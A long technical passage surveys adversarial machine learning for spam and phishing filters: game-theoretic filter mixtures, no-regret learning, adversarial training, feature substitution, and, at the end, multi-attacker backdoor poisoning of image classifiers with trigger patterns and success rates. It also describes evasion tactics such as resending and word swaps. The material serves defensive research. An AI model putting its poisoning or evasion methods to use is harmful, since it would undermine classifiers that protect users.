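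The operator could instead run both filters on every message and block it if either flags it. A could then deliver at most 20% and B at most 30%, or 24% overall. But if each filter blocks 0.1% of ham, running both could block up to 0.2%, whereas the mixture blocks 0.1%. Running both with looser thresholds might well beat the mixture at the same false positive rate, but the operator can't learn this from the game unless the combined filter is among the options. *Learning to Play Stackelberg Security Games* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2018) points out that an algorithm that computes the best strategy is only as good as the game it receives as input.

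### Solving larger games, and the evidence that it helps

With two types and two disguises each, the operator can check every combination of responses by hand. Ten types with three disguises each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. A method from 2008 called DOBSS avoids going through them one by one. It gives each type t and disguise j a variable zₜⱼ, which is 1 if the type uses that disguise and 0 if not, and requires that

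0 ≤ rₜ − Rₜ(q, j) ≤ (1 − zₜⱼ) · M,

where Rₜ(q, j) is the type's payoff from disguise j, rₜ is its best available payoff and M is a very large number. If zₜⱼ is 1, the right-hand side is zero, so disguise j has to give the best payoff. If zₜⱼ is 0, M is so large that the upper limit has no effect. Standard optimisation software can then search for the probabilities and the responses together. The general problem is still NP-hard, so this is practical only for a moderate number of types.

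Zhou and colleagues consider the mixture quite effective, partly because randomness makes it harder for attackers to disguise their messages successfully. Quadri (2024), in *Mixed Bayesian Stackelberg Strategies for Robust Adversarial Classifiers*, reports results for a similar design that classifies images instead of mail. The defender could use a standard network or one retrained on attacked images, and might face a weaker or a stronger attacker. The standard version of one network, ResNet-56, correctly classified 94% of untouched images, 54% under the weaker attack and 23% under the stronger one. The retrained version correctly classified only about 32% of untouched images. The mixture scored between 46% and 49%.

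This is fairly weak support for mixing. Quadri compares the mixture mainly with the worst results of each single network, and the retrained networks were poor. Quadri cites another training method that keeps 89% accuracy on the same kind of images, and with a better single network available, mixing might have added little. The benefit also depended on the defender's beliefs, since the mixture's accuracy rose noticeably only when the defender was at least 60% sure of meeting the weaker attacker.

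### A strategic attacker among ordinary ones

An operator may also want to treat attackers differently, for instance by sending advertisements to the junk folder and phishing to quarantine. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2012), in *A Game-Theoretical Approach for Finding Optimal Strategies in an Intruder Classification Game*, studied a problem of this kind. An intruder on a network is either a spy, who wants the contents of a file server, or a spammer, who mostly attacks the mail server but sometimes hits the file server too. The defender counts hits on the file server over N time slots and calls the intruder a spy if the count reaches a threshold T. The spammer takes no notice of the defender. The spy does, and chooses the number of hits H to maximise

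cₐ · H − c_d · [1 if T ≤ H, otherwise 0],

where cₐ is the value of a hit and c_d the cost of getting caught. The defender wants to catch the spy but pays a penalty for each spammer wrongly called a spy.

No fixed threshold works well, because the spy would stay just below it. In equilibrium (where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone), the defender picks one at random from a range of thresholds, most of which have the same probability, cₐ/c_d. Each extra hit earns the spy cₐ but also takes it past one more threshold. If that threshold has probability cₐ/c_d, the added risk of detection lowers the spy's expected payoff by exactly cₐ, so the spy gains nothing by attacking harder.

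In one example, there are seven time slots, a hit is worth 1, the penalty for getting caught is 15, the penalty for a false alarm is 23, and 20% of intruders are spies. The spammer hits the file server in 10% of slots. In the solution, the defender chooses each threshold from two to seven with probability 1/15. The other 60% of the time, the defender chooses a threshold of eight, which nobody can reach in seven slots, and so calls every intruder a spammer. The defender does this so often because the penalty for a false alarm is high and spies are rare.

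The spy's best strategy is to imitate the spammer. With these numbers, the spy makes two hits 76% of the time and three hits 14% of the time, while the spammer makes two hits 12% of the time and three hits 2.3% of the time. For both, two hits are about 5.4 times as likely as three. If the spy favoured any number in this range more than the spammer's proportions imply, the defender would gain by setting the threshold there more often.

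The phisher could do the same with the bulk seller's mail. If the operator quarantines messages that show enough signs of phishing, such as urgent wording or a new domain, the phisher will want to show about as many signs as advertisements often do. The bulk seller's mail then unintentionally protects the phisher, so a threshold set just high enough to spare nearly all advertisements is less safe than it appears when tested on old mail. However, the solution assumes that the bulk seller never reacts. A real bulk seller also adapts to the filter, so the pattern the phisher imitates would keep changing.

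### What happens when the assumptions are wrong

The nested game requires the operator to know how common each type is. In the example with filters W and L, a wrong estimate does only moderate harm. Suppose the operator sets p = 5/12, believing that A makes 60% of the attacks, but the true figure is 20%. The filter lets through 0.2 × 45% + 0.8 × 55% = 53%, three points more than the best choice would. An operator with no idea of the proportions could set p = 1/3, which lets through 50% whatever the mix. That is one point more than p = 5/12 lets through if the 60% estimate is right, and up to five points less if it is badly wrong. Operators face the same choice between average and worst-case performance when they train a filter.

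The best p also depends on whether the operator counts attacks or weighs them by harm. If one of B's messages does more than 1.5 times as much harm as one of A's, B causes more than half of the expected harm despite making only 40% of the attacks, and the best p is again 1/3. The operator can also use continuous probability distributions to describe uncertainty about the attacker, instead of a few fixed types. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (2021) took this approach and tested the resulting methods on spam data.

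A second assumption, that attackers choose their best response, is false for many attackers. A customer of a phishing kit, for example, may use whatever disguise came with it. If A always disguised its words, filter L alone would let through only 36% of all attacks, compared with 49% for the mixture. Zhou and colleagues accept that equilibrium strategies miss such opportunities, but still advise against departing from them unless the odds are clearly favourable. The example supports their caution, because L alone would let through 66% once A learned to hide its links.

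The mixture in the example does no worse than 49% even against irrational attackers, because the operator there loses exactly what the attackers gain. If an attacker's poor choice reduces deliveries, the operator benefits. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021), whose motivating cases include spam, found a similar safety property in its own model, where the defender's equilibrium strategy also minimises the worst loss attackers could cause.

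Not every game has this property. Suppose a phisher earns slightly more from fake invoices than from fake payroll forms, but the payroll forms do ten times as much harm. A policy designed for a phisher who sends invoices could fail badly if the phisher misjudges the profits and sends payroll forms instead. Brückner and Scheffer similarly warn that when both players move at once, both may do arbitrarily badly if the attacker departs from the equilibrium.

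Collusion breaks a third assumption. Zhou and colleagues assume that no follower's actions influence another's decisions, which lets them solve a separate game for each type. In the example, B is better than A at disguising words. If B shares the technique, A can deliver 55% instead of 45% at p = 5/12, and the overall rate rises from 49% to 55%. The operator could bring it down to 50% by moving to p = 1/3, but only after noticing that A has a new option. Selling B's technique in a kit would have the same effect without collusion.

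Colluding attackers can also change the filters themselves, and calculations based on the original table would not predict the effect. Suppose the voting group reports enough of its own mail as "not spam" to make filter L trust a certain web host, then rents space on that host to A. If this raises A's delivery rate against L from 70% to 95% when A hides its links, then at p = 5/12 A delivers 60% of its mail instead of 45%.

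### Why resending defeats randomness

A mixture limits the share of messages that get through. It does much less to limit the share of attackers who eventually succeed. Suppose the phisher is of type A, so that each message has a 45% chance of arriving. If the phisher sends three to the same accountant and their outcomes are independent, at least one arrives with probability

1 − 0.55³ = 83%.

With eight messages the chance is 99%, and all eight cost $40 at the $5 per message used in the earlier cost example. Resending is much less useful to the bulk seller, who pays for every message and earns roughly in proportion to how many arrive. The 49% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to the damage from bulk mail but a poor one for targeted phishing.

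Repeated attempts weaken any filter, but a random mixture also lets attackers gain by resending an unchanged message. A fixed filter treats identical copies the same way, so resending one gains nothing. Under a mixture, a copy of a message that W blocked may next be checked by L, which may let it through.

The operator could draw a filter once for each campaign and keep using it, which stops identical copies but makes it easier for the phisher to succeed by varying the disguise. Suppose the phisher sends one message with disguised words and another with hidden links. The probability that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 82% if the draw was W and 1 − 0.8 × 0.3 = 76% if it was L, or 78.5% when weighted by how often each filter is drawn. With a fresh draw for each message, the probability would be 70%.

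Picking one filter at random each morning for all of that day's mail is riskier still. If attackers can send test messages to find out which filter is running, they will always pick the right disguise, and 73.5% of attacks will get through, which is worse than using L every day. A random policy therefore depends on limits to probing even more than a fixed one does.

Once the filter has blocked a phishing message to the accountant, the operator can protect better against resending by quarantining anything else from the same campaign, whichever filter would have handled it. This works only if the operator can recognise later messages as part of the campaign, which is difficult when the phisher rewrites each one.

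### Learning while the attackers change

Instead of estimating the proportions once, the operator can adjust the mixture as attacks arrive. Balcan, Blum and colleagues, in *Commitment Without Regrets*, which dates from 2015, studied this for a defender who faces a different attacker in each round. They measured performance by regret. In terms of the example, where aₜ is the type that attacks in round t and pₜ is the mixture in use,

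regret = Σₜ loss(pₜ, aₜ) − min over p of Σₜ loss(p, aₜ).

The second sum is the loss from the best fixed mixture an operator could choose knowing in advance which types would attack. If 600 attacks by A and 400 by B arrive, that mixture would let through 490 on average. An operator who lets through 520 has a regret of 30, or 0.03 per attack. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

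Balcan and colleagues found such algorithms even for sequences of attackers chosen in advance to be as difficult as possible, so the proportions need not stay constant. How fast the operator learns depends on what they see. An operator who can identify each attacker's type can work out how that attacker would have responded to every other mixture, but one who sees only the disguise often can't. At p = 0.5, both A and B disguise their words, so the disguise gives no clue to the type. At p = 0.4, A hides links and B disguises words, so the disguise reveals the type. An operator who sees only disguises may therefore have to use some mixtures that are informative but not the best.

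With T rounds, n possible targets (disguises, in the case of mail) and k types, the regret is at most of the order of

The regret bound scales as √(T · n² · k · log nk) if the operator learns the attacker's type, and as T^(2/3) · n · k · log^(1/3)(nk) if the operator sees only the attack.

To cut the average regret to a tenth, the operator needs 100 times as many rounds under the first formula and 1,000 times as many under the second. Later work has improved on both. *Learning in Auctions* (2015) reduced the average regret to 2√(k/T) in the setting of Balcan and colleagues, regardless of the number of targets. Over 10,000 attacks, that is 2.8 percentage points for two types and 8.9 for 20. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) cites a 2025 result of order √(T log T) for a defender with only partial information about each attacker but some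 side information, which for a mail filter might be the sender's domain. The same work proved a lower limit of order √T, so no algorithm can do much better.

*Lightweight No-Regret Online Learning in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Chen, Ji and Han, 2026) gives a practical algorithm that combines DOBSS with Follow the Perturbed Leader. In outline, the defender keeps a record of past attackers, adds random noise to it, and solves the Bayesian game for the noisy record. Suppose the operator in the example has counted 510 attacks by A and 490 by B. Without noise, the policy would be p = 5/12, and attackers could predict exactly when it would change to 1/3. With noise, the operator sometimes uses 5/12 and sometimes 1/3 while the counts are close, so attackers can't time an attack to the change.

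Several attackers may also act in the same round. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*, found that this need not slow learning much. If the defender has only a few strategies to mix and learns the attackers' types after each round, the number of attackers affects the regret bound only through a logarithm. Their results also cover types that tend to appear together, such as a seller and a phisher who both become active before Christmas. But each attacker in their model makes its own best response to the defender, so the results don't extend to attackers who plan together.

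These guarantees compare the operator with the best fixed mixture of the available filters, and don't ensure that the filter will stop most attacks. If that mixture lets through 49% of attacks, an operator with no regret also lets through 49%. The guarantees are useful when the operator has good filters but doesn't know how to combine them.

They also require the operator to have a complete list of types. Balcan and colleagues proved that if any types may appear, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so average regret may never approach zero. *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* (2026) examined a less hostile case, in which the types are unknown at the start but appear with fixed probabilities. If the defender sees only how attackers respond, no algorithm can guarantee that average regret will approach zero. If the defender also learns each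 attacker's type afterwards, the paper's algorithm provides that guarantee, with total regret of order √T over T rounds, ignoring smaller factors. The algorithm finds the types that appear often enough to matter and divides the possible mixtures into regions where each type's response stays the same. It then discards the regions that cannot contain the best mixture and repeats the process with half the margin of error. These results give a mail provider a practical reason to investigate past attacks, since an analyst who works out what a phisher wanted and could have done supplies the information the algorithm needs.

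A patient attacker can exploit the way the operator learns. Suppose B makes most of the attacks, and the operator, using p = 0.4, counts every message with hidden links as A's and every message with disguised words as B's. If B hides its links for a while, its delivery rate falls from 54% to 48%, but the operator concludes that A is in the majority and settles on p = 5/12 instead of 1/3. B can then go back to disguising words, with a delivery rate of 55% instead of 50%. B gains overall if it keeps sending spam for long enough. The deception works because the algorithm is designed for attackers who do what is best for them today. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) shows how to adapt learning algorithms to patient attackers, starting from methods for short-sighted attackers that still work when some of the responses are misleading.

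## Training a filter against several kinds of disguise

Randomising between filters helps little if the same disguise gets past all of them. The operator can use adversarial training to make each filter harder to fool, by disguising known spam in the ways attackers might and training the filter on the results. With several disguises, the operator must also decide how much weight to give failures against each one, which depends mainly on how easily attackers can switch from one to another.

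### Average loss and worst-case loss

Let aₖ(xᵢ) be message i in disguise k. For ham, aₖ(xᵢ) is simply xᵢ, since attackers disguise only their own mail. One possible goal is to minimise the average loss,

(1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ πₖ · loss(w; aₖ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where w is the filter, yᵢ the true label and πₖ the share of attacks that use disguise k. The alternative is to minimise the worst-case loss,

(1/n) Σᵢ maxₖ loss(w; aₖ(xᵢ), yᵢ),

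which counts each message only in the disguise that the filter handles worst. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, turned both goals into training methods for image classifiers, with equal weights in the average. The "avg" method trains on every attacked version of an example. The "max" method also creates every version but trains only on the one with the highest loss. Either way, the cost of training grows in proportion to the number of attack types.

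Suppose two filters catch these shares of spam:

| | Disguise 1 | Disguise 2 | Fixed mix, 80% disguise 1 | Attackers switch freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 95% | 55% | 87% | 55% |
| Filter B | 74% | 72% | 73.6% | 72% |

Average loss is the right goal when the mix of disguises is known and stable, for instance because most attackers rent a kit that offers only one. Filter A is better in that case if disguise 1 makes up more than 45% of attacks. Worst-case loss is the right goal when attackers can easily find out which disguise works and switch to it. Many real cases fall in between. If a share s of attackers can switch and the rest keep to the 80/20 mix, A catches (87 − 32s)% and B catches (73.6 − 1.6s)%, so B is better once 44% of attackers can switch.

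The last column assumes that attackers use one disguise for every message. A kit that tests and rewrites messages can choose a disguise for each one, and then the filter stops only the messages it would catch in both disguises. That is between 50% and 55% of messages for A and between 46% and 72% for B, depending on how far the misses overlap, so B could be the worse filter. An operator who compares only each filter's lowest catch rate would overlook this, although the worst-case formula accounts for it. Tramèr and Boneh found that the misses overlapped heavily in their image experiments, where most pictures withstood either every type of attack or none. Spam may not follow the same pattern, since a message with a suspicious link and innocent wording can get past the filter in one disguise but not the other.

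### Why discarding words helps an attacker

Operators often discard features that add little accuracy, so that the filter is less likely to learn chance patterns in the training data. Li and Vorobeychik pointed out in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014) that this is risky, because a discarded word may be a good substitute for one that the filter still uses.

Suppose "money" occurs in 30 of 100 spam messages and 3 of 100 ham messages, while "cash" occurs in 2 of 100 of each. "Cash" looks useless, so the operator drops it from the filter. An attacker can now replace "money" with "cash" without changing what the message means to its reader, and so remove a clue that multiplied the odds of spam by ten.

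Earlier models of evasion underestimated how easily an attacker can swap one word for another. In Lowd and Meek's model, every changed feature counts against the attacker, so replacing "money" with "cash" counts as two changes, one word removed and one added. Li and Vorobeychik put interchangeable words into groups and did not count substitutions within a group. An attacker limited to five changes could replace two words under the first model and any number under the second.

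They trained four kinds of filter on corporate mail from Enron, using between 5 and 1,000 words, and then simulated attackers. The filters needed more words to reach their lowest error when there were attackers. When much of the mail was spam, evasion could cause most of the errors, and larger groups of interchangeable words increased the damage.

Their first remedy is to replace the words in each group with a single feature, which is present if a message contains any of them. In the example, assuming no message contains both words, "money or cash" occurs in 32% of spam and 5% of ham, so it multiplies the odds of spam by 6.4 whichever word the attacker chooses. This is weaker evidence than "money" alone used to give, and it also counts against an honest message about a cash payment, which the old filter would have left alone. Grouping worked well on the Enron mail, where it often had a lower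 error rate than two versions of Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filter. It did relatively poorly on Ling-spam, a collection from a linguistics mailing list, but an ordinary filter already made few errors on that collection.

### Inferring attackers' aims from their spam

Li and Vorobeychik's second remedy uses past spam to model a whole collection of attackers. It treats each spam message as the ideal message of a separate attacker, meaning the one that attacker would send if there were no filter. The operator's problem is to

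choose w to minimise α · Σ_ham loss(w·xᵢ, ham) + (1 − α) · Σ_spam loss(w·F(xᵢ, w), spam) + λ‖w‖₁.

F(xᵢ, w) is the message attacker i sends in response to filter w. It is the altered message that gets past the filter with the least effort the attacker can find, or the original if altering it would take too much effort. The number α sets the balance between the two kinds of error, so an operator who considers a blocked ham message nine times as bad as a delivered spam message would choose α = 0.9. The last term favours filters that use few features. The method can therefore discard a feature when that reduces overfitting and keep it when attackers would exploit its absence.

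Solving this for every spam message and every possible disguise would take too much computation, so the method takes two shortcuts. It first sorts the spam into about 100 clusters and treats the average message of each as one attacker. It then starts with a few random disguises, finds the best filter against them, works out how each attacker would respond to that filter, adds those responses to the set of disguises and solves again. It stops when no attacker has a new response.

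The resulting filter did much better than an ordinary filter and both Stackelberg filters on all three data sets, two of which were email. It also used more features when the attackers could send more test messages. However, the attackers were simulated and behaved much as the method assumed.

The formula adds up losses over messages, so it is closer to training on the average loss across attackers than on the worst case. The phisher's few messages therefore have little effect unless the operator gives them more weight. The assumption about ideal messages is also doubtful, because much of the spam in any recent collection is already disguised. The model also assumes that each attacker responds alone, so it does not cover collusion.

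In practice, the method could handle only dozens of features. *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) offered a simpler procedure that can handle thousands and works with any learning algorithm. The operator trains a filter, simulates each attacker's best way round it, adds the successful disguises to the training set as spam and trains again, until no new disguises appear. This usually took between 5 and 20 rounds. Unlike a single round of retraining, it covers the attackers' responses to the new filter as well as the old one. When the procedure finishes, the filter's loss on the enlarged training set is an upper limit on its loss against the simulated attackers. That limit doesn't cover a real attacker who finds a better disguise than the simulation did, although in the experiments the procedure still worked fairly well when the simulation was somewhat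 wrong.

Adding spam without adding ham also shifts the balance between the two errors. If the operator adds three disguised copies of every spam message, the training set has four times as much spam for each ham message. A score of 0.9 from the retrained filter implies odds of 9 to 1, but the real odds are roughly 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69%. The operator would have to raise a threshold of 0.9 to about 0.97 to keep the same standard. Li and Vorobeychik saw no significant harm to accuracy on unattacked data, but they measured overall error, and a mail provider needs to check blocked ham separately. Giving the copies less weight would restore the balance, but the guarantee would no longer hold.

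### Preparing for mild or severe attacks

The operator also has to guess how far attackers will go. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, compared two assumptions. In the free-range model, an attacker can move any feature x by an amount δ anywhere within

C(x_min − x) ≤ δ ≤ C(x_max − x),

where x_min and x_max are the lowest and highest values the feature can take and C, between 0 and 1, is the severity of the attack. If a word can occur from 0 to 10 times and currently occurs 4 times, C = 0.5 allows any change from −2 to +3.

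In the restrained model, the attacker can only move a feature towards its value x* in a typical ham message, and at most by the fraction

C₁ · (1 − C₂ · |x* − x| / (|x| + |x*|))

of the distance. Here a larger C₁ means a stronger attack and a larger C₂ a weaker one. With C₁ = 1 and C₂ = 0.5, a feature can move 70% of the way from 4 to 1 but 93% of the way from 4 to 3. The idea is that large changes spoil the message, as when a pill advertisement barely mentions pills.

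For each assumption, Zhou and colleagues trained a filter to minimise its loss under the worst changes the assumption allowed. They tested the filters on Spambase, an old collection of 4,601 messages, and on web pages, some of them spam. The test attack, which matched neither assumption, moved each spam item some fraction of the way towards a randomly chosen honest one. The table shows accuracy for one setting of each model.

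| Filter prepared for | Email, no attack | Email, spam moved halfway | Web pages, no attack | Web pages, spam moved halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.4% | 76.1% | 87.1% | 65.9% |
| Restrained attack | 87.4% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Severe free-range attack | 82.4% | 81.5% | 60.6% | 60.6% |

The restrained assumption was the better choice here. On email, it lowered accuracy by one point without an attack and raised it by almost nine with one, so it would raise average accuracy if attacks of this strength occurred more than about 10% of the time. Preparing for a severe attack sacrificed more accuracy for no gain at these attack strengths.

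Overall accuracy doesn't show how much ham a filter blocks. On unattacked email, the severe filter made about six more errors per 100 messages than the ordinary one. About 61 of every 100 messages were ham, so if the severe filter missed no more spam than the ordinary one, it blocked almost one extra ham message in ten. On web pages, its accuracy was 60.6% at every attack strength, which suggests that it gave every page the same label. That label was probably "spam", because the weakest filter's accuracy fell to 40% when nearly all the spam got through, so about 60% of the pages must have been spam. Disguise can't fool a filter that labels everything spam, but such a filter is useless because it also blocks every legitimate page.

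When the attack moved spam all the way, each spam message had exactly the same features as some ham message. Every filter then scored between 57% and 60% on email, slightly worse than delivering everything. Training cannot help when the features are identical, so the operator needs features that attackers can't copy so easily.

### Features that are costly to fake

In their 2019 survey, Zhou and colleagues recommend building filters on features that are hard for attackers to change. Attackers must then either leave the evidence in place or spoil their own messages. Kantarcioglu and Xi show with an example in *Adversarial Data Mining* that this difficulty isn't the only consideration. Half the mail is spam, and the filter can use one of three numerical features. Each has an average of 1 in ham, a higher average in spam, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. An attacker can multiply the feature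 by any constant. A delivered message is worth 1 to the attacker, less a penalty for each unit of change. After the attacker chooses, the operator retrains the filter.

| Feature | Average in spam | Penalty per unit of change | Error before attackers adapt | Error after both sides adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 11% | 13% |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 7% | 23% |

Before spammers adapt, with equal amounts of spam and ham, the best threshold is halfway between the two averages and the error is Φ(−d/2), where d is the gap between the averages and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Feature 3 is the most accurate on old mail but the worst in the long run, because spammers can change it with no effort. Feature 1 is so hard to change that its error stays at 16%, but it was never very accurate. Feature 2 is the best choice, although Feature 1 is harder to change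 and Feature 3 is more accurate at first.

The penalty column needs a separate entry for each attacker. A long record of honest mail is hard for the bulk seller to build, but the phisher gets one by hijacking accounts, so a filter that relies on it may have a very low average error and still stop almost no phishing. The phisher would find it harder to hide that the message asks for a password or payment, since the attack achieves nothing without that request. For each type of attacker, the operator should therefore look for at least one feature that is hard to fake or hide. The 2012 models can use this information because their limits on change can differ by feature. The limits can be loose for wording, which is easy to alter, and tight for the age of a domain.

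### Evidence from images

Most experiments on several attack types at once use pictures. The attacker alters the pixels, within some limit, so that the classifier gets the picture wrong but a person sees little difference. An ℓ∞ limit applies to each pixel separately, which allows tiny changes everywhere. An ℓ1 limit applies to the total change, which allows large changes to a few pixels. An ℓ2 limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared changes and falls between the two.

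Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness to one type of attack can rule out robustness to another. In their example, one feature usually matches the correct answer and many others are each weakly related to it. One attacker can reverse the strong feature with a single large change, and another can reverse the weak ones with many tiny changes. For attacks of a certain size, every classifier has an average error of at least 50% across the two, which is no better than always giving the same answer. A mail filter has a similar problem if its only evidence is one bad link and hundreds of slightly suspicious words. Brückner and Scheffer's model tended to spread weight over many features, but that helps little against an attacker who can easily rewrite the whole text.

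Tramèr and Boneh's 2019 experiments showed a milder conflict. On CIFAR10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, a classifier trained only against ℓ∞ attacks got 71.0% right under those attacks, and one trained only against ℓ1 attacks got 66.2% right under those. A classifier trained against both got 61.1% right when the attacker could choose the type of attack for each picture. The ℓ∞ classifier got 16.4% right on the same test.

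Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, added ℓ2 attacks and used different limits, so their CIFAR10 figures aren't directly comparable:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the worst of three attack types |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks only | 83.3% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 attacks only | 90.2% | 27.5% |
| Average over types | 84.6% | 40.6% |
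| Worst type for each picture | 81.0% | 34.9% |
| Multi steepest descent | 81.1% | 47.0% |

Surprisingly, training on the worst type gave a poorer worst case than training on the average, so choosing the right goal evidently doesn't ensure that training will reach it. On handwritten digits the order was reversed, with worst-type training at 42.1% and average training at 34.9%. Both of these simple methods run a separate attack of each type from start to finish. Multi steepest descent, Maini and colleagues' own method, builds a single attack in small steps. At each step it tries a move of every type and keeps the one that increases the loss most. It got the best worst-case result on both data sets, with 58.4% on the digits.

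Attackers can also combine types of disguise. Tramèr and Boneh mixed noise with small rotations, scaling each down to keep the attacker's total allowance the same. When the attacker could mix the two instead of having to choose one, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on the digits. A filter that withstands misspelling and hidden links separately may likewise fail when a message has a little of each, so the training set should include mixtures.

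Recent results are only slightly better. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trained one classifier against ℓ1 attacks and another against ℓ∞ attacks, then searched for a curve of classifiers between them. They picked several from the curve as specialists and added routers that choose a specialist for each picture. Accuracy under the worst of three attack types rose from 15.86% for the best earlier method to 18.23% on a set with 100 categories, and from 37.52% to 39.65% on a second set. An attacker can try to steer an input to the wrong specialist, so Zhang and Wang excluded any specialist that was too weak against the other types. A mail provider with separate filters for advertising and phishing would need the same precaution against a phishing message that looks like an advertisement.

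Testing against a single type of attack still overstates robustness. *Auto-ART* (2026) examined ten image classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Their average accuracy over several attack types was 12.3 percentage points lower than their accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks alone, and their accuracy under the worst type was 23.5 points lower.

### Disguises that appear after release

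A filter can't be trained on a disguise that nobody has thought of yet. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies how to update an image classifier as new attacks appear. It defines success as keeping the loss on a new attack below one limit during a grace period and below a stricter limit afterwards. For example, an operator might tolerate a filter that misses 30% of spam in a new disguise for the first week, but only 5% after that.

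The obvious response to a new attack is to continue training the existing classifier on it. This is much quicker than starting again, but Dai and colleagues found that it weakens the classifier against the old attacks. Spammers who return to last year's disguise would benefit. Including old attacks in the update helps, and so does a penalty on how far an attack can move the classifier's scores:

total loss = loss on attacked examples + λ · (average over examples of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖),

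where h(x) is the list of scores for an unaltered example, x′ is an attacked version and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning is that if neither of two attacks can move the scores far, the classifier can't do much worse under one than under the other. Dai and colleagues proved a bound of this kind. It makes no promise about a truly new attack, because nobody can say in advance how far that attack will move the scores.

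In tests with attacks arriving one after another, the penalty raised accuracy under the worst known attack by 5.48 percentage points. In separate tests of the updating step, the gain was up to 7.85 points. A penalty based on random noise, which needs less computation, also made the first version of a classifier more robust to unfamiliar attacks, but it did not work well enough as a substitute during updates.

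### What carries over to mail

The general lessons probably hold for text: robustness to one disguise is weak evidence of robustness to another, attackers can combine disguises, and training only on the newest one weakens protection against the rest. The percentages don't apply to text, because a limit on pixel changes keeps a picture recognisable, but no similar number measures whether an advertisement still sells. Counting changed words doesn't work, since one changed word can ruin a message and a language model can replace every word without losing the meaning. In mail the real limit on attackers is profit, so cost models like Li and Vorobeychik's are more relevant than pixel limits, even though their experiments are older and used simpler filters.

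Good training examples are also harder to generate for text than for images. Image attacks follow the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the loss. Words don't change by tiny amounts, so the operator must search through substitutions or ask a language model for rewrites, then check that the results would still work as spam. Otherwise, the filter may become robust only to rewrites that no attacker would send.

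The image experiments attack pictures of every category, whereas someone evading a spam filter alters only spam. The operator can therefore set the threshold on real, unaltered ham and keep false positives at their previous level. In exchange for robustness, the new filter then misses more undisguised spam.

### The price in blocked ham

If the operator leaves the threshold alone, training against several disguises also makes the filter block more ham. Take the small firm with 600 ham and 400 spam messages a week, and suppose that all the spam is disguised and attackers switch freely, using one disguise at a time. Filter B catches 72% of the spam and A catches 55%, so B catches 68 more spam messages a week. Suppose B also blocks two more ham messages. If blocking one ham message is as bad as delivering nine spam messages, the extra harm equals 18 delivered spam messages, and B is still better.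 If it is as bad as delivering 99, the extra harm equals 198, and the firm should keep A. With the fixed 80/20 mix, A catches more spam and blocks less ham.

In Maini and colleagues' image experiments, the classifier with the best worst-case accuracy was nine points less accurate on clean images than the ℓ2 specialist. Commercial spam filters block well under 1% of legitimate mail, so if the image results carried over to mail, even a small fraction of that loss would be unacceptable if it fell on legitimate messages.

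The damage is also likely to fall on particular senders. Disguised spam imitates some kind of ham, and training on it makes the filter more likely to block that kind. If the operator trains on phishing messages disguised as invoices, real invoices are the mail most at risk. Suppose real invoices make up 2% of ham, and the share of them that the filter blocks rises from 0.1% to 2.1%. The overall false positive rate goes up by only 0.04 percentage points, but a supplier who sends 1,000 invoices a month now has 21 blocked instead of one.

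## Whether attackers who poison the same data help or hinder one another

Training a filter on disguised spam prepares it for evasion, but this relies on most of the training labels being correct. If several attackers poison those labels at once, their efforts might cancel out, all the attacks might work, or one attacker might make another's job easier. Experiments, mostly on image classifiers rather than mail filters, have produced all three outcomes.

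### Attackers who got in each other's way

In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on data supplied 40% by a defender and 60% by independent attackers. Each attacker put its own random pattern of coloured pixels on a fifth of its pictures and gave them the label it wanted the classifier to predict. In the main experiment, on handwritten digits, every attacker chose the label "2".

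| Number of attackers | Attack success rate of each |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% |
| 2 | 55.0%, 51.1% |
| 3 | 24.4%, 25.0%, 31.6% |
| 4 | 11.6%, 13.3%, 5.0%, 9.1% |
| 5 | 13.3%, 13.3%, 11.6%, 13.3%, 5.0% |

A random guess among ten digits would be "2" about 10% of the time, so the backdoors had almost stopped working with four or five attackers. On CIFAR10, the set of small photographs, a single attacker succeeded 85.0% of the time, while success rates with five attackers ranged from 3.3% to 18.3%.

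Total damage fell more slowly than each attacker's success rate. If every attacker submits 100 pictures with its trigger, one attacker gets about 95 misclassified, two get about 106 between them, and five get about 57. Adding a second attacker therefore slightly increased the total damage, even though each attacker's success rate nearly halved.

The balance was also easy to upset. When one of the five attackers poisoned 40% of its pictures instead of 20%, and used a larger and denser pattern, its success rate on the digits rose from 13.3% to 98.3%. The other four ended up between 3.3% and 25.0%. When all five poisoned 90% of their pictures, none had a success rate above 3.1%. Datta and colleagues compare this to mutually assured destruction, and argue that attackers who agreed to hold back would be tempted to break the agreement.

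Some of these figures are hard to explain. In the 90% case, more than half of the training pictures had both a trigger and the label "2", yet the model labelled only about 3% of pictures with triggers as "2", which is worse than guessing. With four attackers on the photographs, the average success rate was 13% in one experiment and 48% in another that apparently used the same settings. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain.

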